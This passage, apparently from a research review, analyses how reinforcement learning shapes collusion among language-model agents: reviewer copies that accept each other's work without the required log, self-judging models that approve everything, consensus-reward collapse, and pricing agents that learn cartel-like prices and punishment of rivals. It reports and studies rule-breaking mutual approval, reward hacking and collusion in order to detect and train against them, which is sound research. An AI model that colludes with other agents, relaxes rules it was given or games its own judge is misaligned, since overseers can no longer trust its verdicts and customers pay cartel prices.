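The incentive to accept comes from the reward, so it exists under any estimator that follows the expected reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar proposition for a model rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. Gradient ascent on that reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not the answer is correct. The proposition is about the objective, so it doesn't depend on a particular baseline or divisor.

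Dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes how fast the reviewer moves towards accepting everything. For a reviewer with one parameter and groups of eight, the average gradient towards acceptance is 2.1 times as large as with mean subtraction alone when the reviewer accepts half the time, and 3.0 times as large when it accepts 99% of the time. An optimiser such as Adam largely cancels a constant factor, so the remaining effect comes from the increase from 2.1 to 3.0, which makes the last stretch towards unanimity about 1.4 times as fast.

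The group mean instead hides how low the shared outcome is. Eight rollouts that all earn 0.2 get the same zero advantages as eight that all earn 1, so a trainer has to look at the raw rewards to tell them apart. A different constant baseline would not help the agents escape a low outcome, because they escape only if they sample something better. If one of the eight rollouts earned 1 and the others 0.2, its advantage would be +2.65. The low outcome therefore lasts only where better rollouts are very rare or require both agents to change at once, as in the Climb Game.

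### A game in which following the rule looks like a mistake

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies mutual approval in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced earlier that year. Two copies of a model play ten episodes. In each episode, each agent uses tools to solve its own task, such as analysing code or extracting records, and the tools leave a log. The agents then exchange five rounds of messages and decide whether to accept each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept the other's work only if it has received the other's complete log.

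This is impossible in the main setting because messages can have at most 200 characters, so five rounds allow about 1,000, while a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000. The rule therefore allows the agents only to reject the work. After each episode, however, they learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work, and each match earns 10 points. Both agents then write a private reflection, which stays in their memory. The prompt contains two conflicting demands, to maximise reward and to follow the rule.

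If the other agent's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it unseen earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. The untrained model solves about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earns about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3, whatever the other agent decides. The agents can therefore reach mutual acceptance without agreements or threats, unlike a cartel in the strict sense, which has to punish deviation. Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without seeing the log.

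An obvious remedy is a penalty for accepting bad work. Let a correct verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. Accepting unseen work then earns $p - (1-p)(1+\lambda)$ on average, and rejecting it earns $1 - 2p$. Acceptance pays more unless

$$\lambda \geq \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

| Share of work that is correct | 60% | 75% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
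|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty needed | 1 | 4 | 11.4 | 36 | 196 |

The better the agents are at their tasks, the larger the penalty has to be, because a reviewer that approves everything without checking is rarely wrong. Luo and colleagues add that a large penalty lets rare events dominate the variance of the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation could make such a penalty useless. Suppose a trainer sets it to 20, well above the threshold when 87% of the work is correct, and all eight reviews in a group concern the same piece of work. Four reviewers accept and four reject. If the work is correct, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the normalised advantages are +1 for accepting and −1 for rejecting. If it is wrong, accepting earns −21 and rejecting earns 1, but the standard deviation is now 11, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The average advantage of accepting is $0.87 - 0.13 = +0.74$,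 and a penalty of any size would leave it unchanged. With the mean-only advantage, the average is $0.87 - 0.13 \times 11 = -0.56$, and training correctly favours rejection. The penalty would still have some effect under normalisation if the quality of the work varied within the group. Luo and colleagues did not train on an outcome reward, with or without a penalty, so this prediction is untested.

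### Learned in context or learned in the weights

The untrained agents' weights do not change during the ten episodes. Only the text in their memory does, so no baseline or divisor operates during the game. (The model's earlier training may have made it responsive to reward messages.)

The agents come to approve each other through the reflections they write. In the trajectories that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6 wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. Among those still rejecting, 63.8% accepted in the next episode after such a reflection, compared with 11.4% after any other reflection. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

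Clearing the memory should remove collusion learned in context, but collusion learned in the weights would still be there from the first episode. The untrained model starts every game by following the rule, which is consistent with learning in context. Swapping the partner is a weaker test because the memory remains. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cahyono in which colluding agents kept accepting unverified work after their partner had been replaced and the incentive removed. Training on the game's reward would be a direct way to move the habit from memory into the weights.

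### Rewarding the evidence

PROVE does the reverse and trains the weights to resist what the memory suggests. The agents see the same feedback as before, but the trainer uses a separate reward for each verdict:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

A program searches the messages to check whether the log arrived. Without the log, rejection always scores one point higher, so the reward needs no penalty that grows with competence. Training also includes a second setting in which the log can be sent. When it arrives, a correct verdict earns more than refusing to look, so rejecting everything is not the best policy.

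Each model call gets its own group-relative advantage. The trainer runs each sequence of tasks four times and compares a verdict's reward only with the rewards for the same agent's verdicts in the same episode of the other three rollouts. It subtracts the mean of the four rewards and divides by their standard deviation. A message gets the average reward of the two verdicts in its episode, and a reflection gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. Calls in which an agent works on its own task get +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

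Luo and colleagues compare individual verdicts because using one return per rollout can give unsupported acceptances a positive advantage. In their example, three rollouts contain one unsupported acceptance each and a fourth contains two, so the returns are −1, −1, −1 and −2. Standard GRPO then gives every call in the first three rollouts an advantage of +0.58, including the unsupported acceptances.

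Dividing by the group's standard deviation, which helps preserve mutual approval under a shared acceptance reward, helps reduce it under the evidence-based reward. If one of the four rollouts rejects without the log and the others accept, the rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −1, and the rejecting rollout gets an advantage of +1.73. But if all four accept, the advantages are zero and the evidence-based reward provides no training signal. The untrained pairs colluded in 97.5% of episodes after the sixth, so if rollouts were independent, at least 90% of the groups for those verdicts would be unanimous. Training on six-episode games covers the earlier period, when agents' verdicts are still changing.

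The training run was small, with 192 games and an adapter (a small set of added weights) for Qwen3.6-27B. Luo and colleagues tested it on ten new task sequences and compared it with the models in the original study, all in the setting where the log cannot be sent:

| Model | Collusive episodes | Games with any collusion | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 65.0% | 100% | 87.0% |
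| Qwen3.6-27B, PROVE | 1.0% | 10% | 87.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 40% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0% | 90% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.0% | 90% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.0% | 100% | 83.5% |

The 64-point drop has a 95% interval of 58 to 69 points, which reflects variation between task sequences but not between training runs. The other models had no training in this game, so the table can't be used to compare training methods. It is also only weak evidence that competence makes models more likely to collude. The five most successful of the original study's ten models all colluded in at least 68% of episodes, but Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded most often and had one of the lowest success rates.

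Pairing a trained agent with an untrained one shows that the change is in the weights. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained. Its untrained partner still did so in 69.0%, only slightly below that baseline. This also fits the reward calculation, which rewards an agent for accepting whether or not the other agent accepts in return.

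The trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong, and more often than before, because they rejected more. After such feedback, they relaxed the rule in 32% of reflections, compared with 78% for the untrained model. When they relaxed it, they accepted without the log in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% for the untrained model.

When the complete log arrived, the agents accepted 92.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as before, so they had not learned to reject everything. But they became no better at judging work they could read. The share of bad work they rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4% largely because they rejected nearly everything when no log could arrive.

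Training the task-solving calls reduced collusion and raised task success. After four updates, a run without this training had a collusion rate of 25.0% in six-episode games and a task success rate of 80.8%, compared with 8.3% and 86.7% for a run with it. The reviewer and the worker share weights, so changing one without a training signal for the other can make the other worse.

### Generators that judge their own work

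Training can also make a judge more permissive when the same model writes the responses and judges them. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, used GRPO to train a model that wrote responses and then checked them against a list of requirements. Its score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the reward it gave itself improved. They call this "always-yes collapse". Because the two roles share weights, training can raise the reward by improving the responses or by approving more of them. Once every response passes, the reward gives the generator no training signal.

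When a frozen copy of the initial model did the judging, the score was 73.8% after 200 steps of GRPO. The model did not improve, but it did not collapse either, which suggests that the changing judge, rather than the estimator, caused the earlier collapse. The comparison is rough because the two runs differ in length. With labelled examples for the judge and a penalty on suspicious approvals, the self-judging model reached 77.0%.

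A similar problem can arise when models write tests for their own code. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding a test because correct programs pass it encourages trivial tests. The measured harm can be small. In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026), average coding accuracy was 33.9% with this kind of reward and 35.9% with a reward for tests that separate better programs from worse ones. Two full runs of the paper's method differed by 0.6 points. Training without any test-writing gave 33.5%, slightly below the result with either reward.

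*Code-A1* (2026) describes "self-collusion", in which a model that can see its own code writes easy tests for it. The paper removes the common interest by training two separate models with opposing rewards. Mutual approval is then no longer rewarded, but the opposing rewards make cycling possible again.

### Solvers that agree with themselves

In proposer–solver training, an answer can be rewarded for matching other rollouts in the same group. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, had a model write short Python programs and predict their output. In some runs, an answer's reward was the share of the group's 16 answers that matched it. If 15 answers agree and one differs, the 15 each earn 15/16 and the other earns 1/16. After normalisation, the differing answer's advantage is −3.87, even if it is the only correct one. Within about 200 steps, the reward was close to its maximum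 and accuracy was close to zero.

In Pu and colleagues' experiments, whether training stayed stable or collapsed depended on a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, the agreement reward raised accuracy from about 14% to 67%. Without it, even rewards based on the true output failed, because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output was ambiguous. Scoring the proposer against true outputs made the agreement-seeking solver collapse faster, which they attribute to clean, well-structured tasks being the easiest to agree on. They also say that group-relative advantages make consensus the easiest direction for the policy to move in, but the reward favors consensus under any estimator, and all their runs, including the stable ones, used GRPO with standard-deviation normalization.

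This drift can also occur when the problems are fixed. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, found that when a model trained on the majority vote of its own answers to mathematics problems, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training on rewards a model derives from its own outputs eventually collapses however the hyperparameters are tuned, though it degrades relatively slowly with majority voting.

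Joint training can also improve a judge. Pan and colleagues trained one model to both solve problems and check solutions. The checking task had equal numbers of majority answers to approve and minority answers to reject, so a judge that approved everything would match only half the labels. The training again divided advantages by the standard deviation. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at checking its own MATH500 solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) likewise reports that updating the generator and verifier together lowered the verifier's combined rate of false approvals and false rejections.

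### Whether normalisation is to blame

None of these studies isolates group normalisation as a cause of mutual approval. PROVE and CoVerRL both divide by the standard deviation and end with stricter judges, so the division is not enough to cause the problem. The closest comparison of estimators is in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), where single agents trained with a loophole in the reward learned to exploit it under both RLOO and GRPO. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so exploiting a reward does not require the division. However, both methods use a group baseline.

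A direct test would train the same proposer and reviewer several times with and without the division, keeping the reward, the tasks and the average step size the same. It would also give the reviewer work with known defects and record how often the reviewer accepts it, because a pair that approves everything can earn the same reward as a pair that does everything well.

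## Pricing and trading agents trained against copies and rivals

A price cartel, unlike mutual approval, needs a threat to sustain it, because each firm could earn more right away by undercutting the other. High prices therefore count as collusion only if the rival would punish a cut. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models with GRPO to set prices and trade assets, then tested whether they would punish a competitor that cheated.

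### Two markets and one scale

In the pricing game, two firms set prices at the same time, period after period, and each unit costs them 1. Firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

and earns $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. At the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both firms charge 1.473. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.925 and earn 1.51 times as much.

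The trading market is the Kyle market, a standard model of trading on private information. Two informed traders learn an asset's value $v$ and place orders, while other traders place random orders. A market maker sees only the total order and sets a price in proportion to it, so a large order moves the price against the trader who placed it. An informed trader's intensity is its order divided by $v$. In the basic version, each informed trader has an intensity of 0.71 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.53 in a cartel, and the cartel earns 9/8 of the Nash profit.

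Tran and Yu place each outcome on an index that is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly or cartel outcome. For prices, the index is $(\bar p - 1.473)/(1.925 - 1.473)$, where $\bar p$ is the average price.

A high index doesn't show why the agents reached it. Suppose both traders always order exactly $v$, so their intensity is always 1. In the basic market, this rule scores about −1.7, which is far more competitive than Nash. If the volume of random orders doubles, the Nash intensity rises to 1.41 and the cartel intensity to 1.06, and the same rule scores about +1.2. The traders now look like a cartel, although neither has changed its behaviour or would respond if the other cheated.

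### Forcing one firm to cheat

Tran and Yu measure how a rival would respond to a price change by copying a running market, including the agents' histories and all future random draws. In the copy, they change one firm's price for a single period, for example by cutting it 10%, and then let both versions continue. If both firms were charging 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next period has matched the cut in full, a response of 1 per unit. The shared draws remove most other differences between the two versions, as they do within a training group.

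The test also measures the deviator's gain, which is its extra discounted profit over the period of the cut and the next eight periods, in units of one period's Nash profit. Neither measure alone shows that a high price is enforced. A firm that only maximises its current profit also follows a rival's cut, by roughly 0.4 for each unit of the cut, and a cut from a price near Nash loses money even if the rival ignores it. Tran and Yu therefore count a high price as enforced only if the index is at least 0.5, the rival follows a 10% cut by more than a firm maximising its current profit would, and the cut loses money.

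They checked the test on copies of Qwen3-8B instructed to punish undercutting, which should fail it. These copies responded by 1.72 per unit, and the price cut lost money.

### Credit for later profits

Most of the trained agents were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters. Tran and Yu also trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompt contains a description of the market, the last eight periods and an instruction to maximize total profit, with no mention of collusion or punishment.

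A training session lasts 16 periods, and a group contains eight sessions with the same random draws. The credit for the action in period $t$ is the agent's own profit $r$ from then on:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{16} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

The trainer subtracts the group's mean credit for the same period and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Since every group has the same divisor, the division doesn't reweight groups as standard GRPO does. With no KL penalty and only one update per batch, the method amounts to REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline.

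The discount factor $\gamma$ determines whether an agent can learn from a rival's later reaction. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price by 10% for one period, gaining 0.31 of a period's Nash profit. If the rival copies the cut in the next period, after the first firm has returned to the monopoly price, the first firm loses 0.45. With $\gamma = 0$, only the gain counts, so training favours the cut. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the credit changes by $0.31 - 0.9 \times 0.45 = -0.10$, so training discourages it.

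### Self-play and fixed rules

Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged far more than a monopolist would, with an index of 13, and earned only 0.13 times the Nash profit. After 150 iterations of self-play with $\gamma = 0.9$, it priced at 0.50 above cost in almost every period, for an index of 0.06. It did not change its price when its rival cut prices by 10%. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount in the game by ten, it still added 0.50, although the Nash markup was now 4.73. The model had learned a fixed markup that suited the training market, and it would not exploit or punish a rival.

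Self-play in trading produced results that looked much more like collusion. With twice the basic volume of random orders, Qwen3-0.6B learned to order exactly the value in its prompt. Its index was 1.18 and its profit was 1.15 times the Nash profit, about what a cartel would earn. But when one trader deviated, the other did not respond, and the best one-period deviation would have gained 24% of a period's Nash profit. The model placed the same orders when it traded alone, and it learned the same rule with $\gamma = 0$, where punishment cannot matter. Qwen3-4B also reached an index of 1.18, while Qwen3-1.7B ended near Nash with an index of 0.12.

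Training did not correct this profitable mistake because the model no longer varied its orders. In the last five iterations, all eight sessions in every group earned the same return, so every advantage was zero. Profits were high because the orders had settled early on a number that happened to favour both traders.

### Whose profit the update raises

There is a tempting explanation for high prices in self-play. Both firms are the same model, so an update that raises one firm's price also raises the other's, and training might therefore find whatever is best for the pair. Individual rewards do not work this way. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be prices drawn independently from the same policy, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two profits. The gradient of the joint profit is

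$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r_1 + r_2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_1\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_1) + r_2\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_2)\big]}_{\text{own profit}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_2\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_1) + r_1\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_2)\big]}_{\text{the other firm's profit}}$$

Training on individual profits estimates only the first part. Subtracting a firm's mean profit over $G$ sessions multiplies that part by $(G-1)/G$ but does not add the second part. Rewarding each firm with $r_1 + r_2$ would add it.

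The difference can reverse what a model learns. Suppose each firm charges 2.00 or 1.80 with equal probability and credit covers only the current period:

| Reward and sampling | Average advantage of 2.00 | Average advantage of 1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit, independent prices | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Joint profit, independent prices | +0.015 | −0.015 |
| Own profit, both firms always draw the same price | +0.015 | −0.015 |

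The last row shows why the firms' prices must be sampled independently. If a program gave both copies the same prompt and the same random number, they would always choose the same price. Each firm's profit would then reflect both firms charging that price, so individual rewards would favour the cartel. A trainer can share random draws across a group's sessions, but shouldn't use the same draws to sample both firms' actions.

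Mistakes in the baseline push the other way. If the group mean pools both firms' profits over $G$ sessions, it includes the rival's profit from the same session, and the firm's own price affects that profit. On average, the update then increases

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{2G}\Big) r_1 - \frac{1}{2G}\, r_2$$

so it favours hurting the rival a little. The demand formula shows where prices would settle with one-period credit:

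| What the trainer uses | Price | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit, separate mean for each firm | 1.473 | 0.00 |
| Own profit, mean over both firms in eight sessions | 1.448 | −0.06 |
| Own profit, mean over both firms in one session | 1.250 | −0.49 |
| Joint profit | 1.925 | 1.00 |

With eight sessions, pooling costs only a few cents and would not produce a cartel. Averaging the two firms' profits within a single session would not produce one either, and it is much worse because it rewards each firm only for earning more than the other.

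Experiments with other general-sum games also give evidence against accidental cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models on social dilemmas, where each player gains by being selfish but two selfish players do worse than two cooperative ones. They rewarded each agent individually and used a leave-one-out mean over games with the same random seed as the baseline. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, average rewards moved to the level of greedy play.

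Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, puts the other player's interests back into the update. If $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ are the two players' advantages at time $t$, player 1 trains on

$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. When player 1 has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive, and the update favours actions that help player 2. When player 1 has done badly, it favours actions that hurt player 2. Piche and colleagues use this reciprocity to get cooperation that greedy players cannot exploit. In a pricing game, the same reciprocity could support a cartel at the customers' expense.

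Individual rewards can still lead to high prices in a repeated game if $\gamma$ is above zero and the rival reacts to price cuts. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a learner cannot discover collusion while its rival sets prices at random, because that rival never punishes a cut. An untrained copy that ignores its rival does not punish cuts either, so Tran and Yu also trained against two scripted rivals that do react.

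### Rivals that copy and rivals that cheat

One scripted rival plays tit-for-tat, starting at the monopoly price and then charging whatever the agent charged in the previous period. The agent learned to keep its price at about the monopoly level with $\gamma = 0.9$, but with $\gamma = 0$ it undercut the rival until prices reached the Nash level.

The other rival charges the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cheats by cutting it by 10–25% in about half the periods. It stops cheating, for ten periods, only if the agent answers a cut with a price war, which means a price at least 0.1 below both the cut price and the Nash price.

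Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run against each partner, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Training partner | Price index | Response to a 10% cut, per unit | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The model trained against tit-for-tat and the one trained against the cheater both charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit, but they responded in opposite ways when a rival cut its price. The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned not to cut its price. Its training rival never cut first, so it had no experience of answering a cut, and its copies could undercut each other freely. All three seeds gave this result.

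The model trained against the cheater learned to copy its rival's last price. This was profitable in training because the cheater often returns to the monopoly price in the next period, just as the model undercuts it. The model learned the rule to exploit a cheater, but the rule also punishes cheating when both firms follow it. When Tran and Yu put this model in a market with the one trained against tit-for-tat, it matched the other model's price cut in full, and the cut lost 0.49. When it cut its own price, the other model did not respond, and the cut gained 0.40.

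Results varied considerably over nine runs against the cheater:

| Outcome when paired with a copy | Seeds | Gain from a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| High price, and the cut loses | 4 | −0.18 to −0.06 |
| High price, but the cut pays | 3 | +0.08 to +0.35 |
| Price falls, often to cost or below | 2 | −0.67 and −0.63 |

In the last row, the cuts also lose money, but there is no high price for them to enforce. In one of these pairs, the copies kept undercutting each other until they were selling below cost, although the model had behaved like the others during training.

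Even in the four successful pairs, enforcement was weak. The demand formula shows what a firm gains by cutting its price from 2.00 for one period, and what it loses in the next period if it returns to 2.00 and the rival copies the cut. The last column gives Tran and Yu's measurements for the first seed over nine periods, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| Size of the cut | Gain in the first period | Loss when copied | Measured gain |
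|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.08 | +0.07 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.21 | +0.11 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.43 | −0.06 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.85 | −1.22 |

Copying deters only large price cuts. Since 2.00 is above the monopoly price, a small cut also moves both firms towards a more profitable price, so the firm that cuts can earn more even when its rival matches it.

A 10% cut is so close to the threshold that the length of the test can change the result. If two copies take turns making the cut, starting with the deviator, then with a discount factor of 0.95 the deviator gains 0.20 over nine periods but loses 0.06 over eight and 0.18 over an infinite horizon. The count of four enforcing pairs out of nine therefore depends on the test's setup as well as on chance.

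Training these copies further in self-play did not strengthen the enforcement. Tran and Yu trained the first seed for 50 more iterations, but every group was unanimous, so the rewards gave no training signal. The copies still matched a 10% price cut at first, but their response now faded, and the cut gained 0.08.

### The price war that models rarely tried

The agents did not learn the price war in any of the nine runs. Fighting one costs 27% of a period's Nash profit, but answering every cheat with a war would earn 5% more over a session than matching the cuts. The delay before the benefit was not the obstacle, since Tran and Yu calculated that a war early in a session would get about one Nash profit more credit than matching the cut. In a group with one war and seven matches, the advantages before scaling would be about +0.88 for the war and −0.13 for each match.

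Such groups were rare because each run sampled the war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. If a run sampled it 15 times, only 0.3% of groups of eight answers would include it. The other groups include no war to compare with other answers, so its probability grows very slowly from 0.04%, like that of a rarely played move in rock-paper-scissors.

Before training, larger models were no more likely to try the war. The four Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters chose it twice in 31,543 answers. Making the war more valuable didn't lead the models to use it either. Against rivals that cheated more often, it would have earned 9–19% more than any alternative, but the models stopped setting high prices and settled at the Nash equilibrium.

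To test whether lack of sampling was the cause, Tran and Yu replaced one answer to a cheat in ten with a war and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. They counted only the model's own answers when measuring what it had learned:

| Forced during training | Seeds | Wars among the model's own answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0% |
| War after a cheat | 4 | 30–58% |
| War after a cheat, but left out of the update | 1 | 0% |
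| The war price when there was no cheat | 1 | 2% |
| A random price after a cheat | 3 | 0%, 20% and 40% |

The model learned to wage a price war only when the war followed a cheat and counted toward the training update. In the first seed, the rival cheated 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8, and the model's profit rose from 1.30 to 1.40 times the Nash profit.

This experiment deliberately departs from the ordinary policy gradient. If the model would choose the war 0.04% of the time and the trainer forces it 10% of the time, an unbiased update would give each forced war a weight of about 0.004, making the average update the same as it would be without forcing. The experiment instead gave forced wars full weight, so the model partly imitated them. A baseline also changes the average update in this setting, because the proof that it has no effect on the average assumes that the model chose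 its own action.

Learning to fight price wars did not reliably lead the copies to enforce a cartel. In three of the four seeds, the copies charged 2.00 and matched a 10% cut only once, so the cut was still profitable. These copies fought price wars mainly in situations like those in training, such as after a large cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. Only the fourth seed's copies fought a price war at their usual price, where a 10% cut lost 2.17.

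PPO provides a check on the group baseline because its critic can give nonzero advantages even when all eight answers agree. In three seeds, PPO also learned to match cuts and almost never tried the war, sampling it 11 to 24 times in about 30,000 answers. The group mean was therefore not the only obstacle. A critic can make a common answer more or less likely, but it can't provide experience of an answer the model doesn't sample. All three pairs enforced a high price in the main test, though one did so narrowly and failed in a repeat. PPO also made two passes over each batch, so the baseline was not the only difference between the methods.

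### Learners that try every price

A tabular Q-learner stores an estimated value for each price in each situation it can recognise, and updates that estimate whenever it tries the price. It chooses prices at random at first, then less often as training continues. Against the cheater, 49 of 50 Q-learners used the price war in at least 10% of their answers. But they had three million periods of experience, about 30 times as much as the language models. With an amount of experience closer to GRPO's, only one in 50 used it at all. When Tran and Yu paired the fully trained learners with copies, 14 pairs held a high price, and 10 of those enforced it.

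Learners can still misjudge actions after trying all of them. In the trading market, Q-learners reached an index of 0.86, yet rivals did not respond when one learner deviated, and the deviation gained 23% of a period's Nash profit. Random orders from other traders sometimes made aggressive orders look bad, and the learners then stopped trying them. The effect disappeared when learners updated the values of all possible orders after every period, including orders they had not placed.

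Tran and Yu use Q-learners trained against each other in the pricing game as their example of a known punisher. These learners answered a price cut with a drop 1.3 times as large, and the cut lost money. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examined 1,024 pairs of such learners and questioned whether this response is punishment. A one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best plan over many periods gained 17.5% on average. A price rise triggered the same kind of price drop as a cut, which Tran and Yu also observed. When agents from different runs played each other, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices last because the agents never try the profitable deviations.

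By that stricter standard, the language models trained against the cheater do not enforce a cartel either, because small price cuts are still profitable. Tran and Yu use "enforced" to mean only that the particular cut they tested loses money. But unlike the Q-learners, the language model copied price rises as well as cuts, and it still punished a rival it had not met in training. It seems to carry its rule over to new rivals, whereas the Q-learners' high prices depend on the particular pair that trained together.

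### How far the results extend

All the trained models were small and used adapters instead of full training, and each saw only about 100,000 periods of play. The number of seeds is a more serious limit, since four successes in nine runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 79%. With the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and Llama, three of nine pairs enforced a high price against a 10% cut. Some pairs also lost their high prices when Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, so the models had partly learned particular numbers.

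A larger model might start with behaviour that these models never tried. Tran and Yu tested GPT-5.2 without training it, with a prompt that let it keep written plans. It matched a 10% price cut in full, but when they told it to consider only the current period, it responded only about as much as a best responder would. Only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. If copies of such a model were trained against each other, their play would include responses to price cuts from the first batch onward, so the outcome could differ from the fixed markup that Qwen3-0.6B learned.
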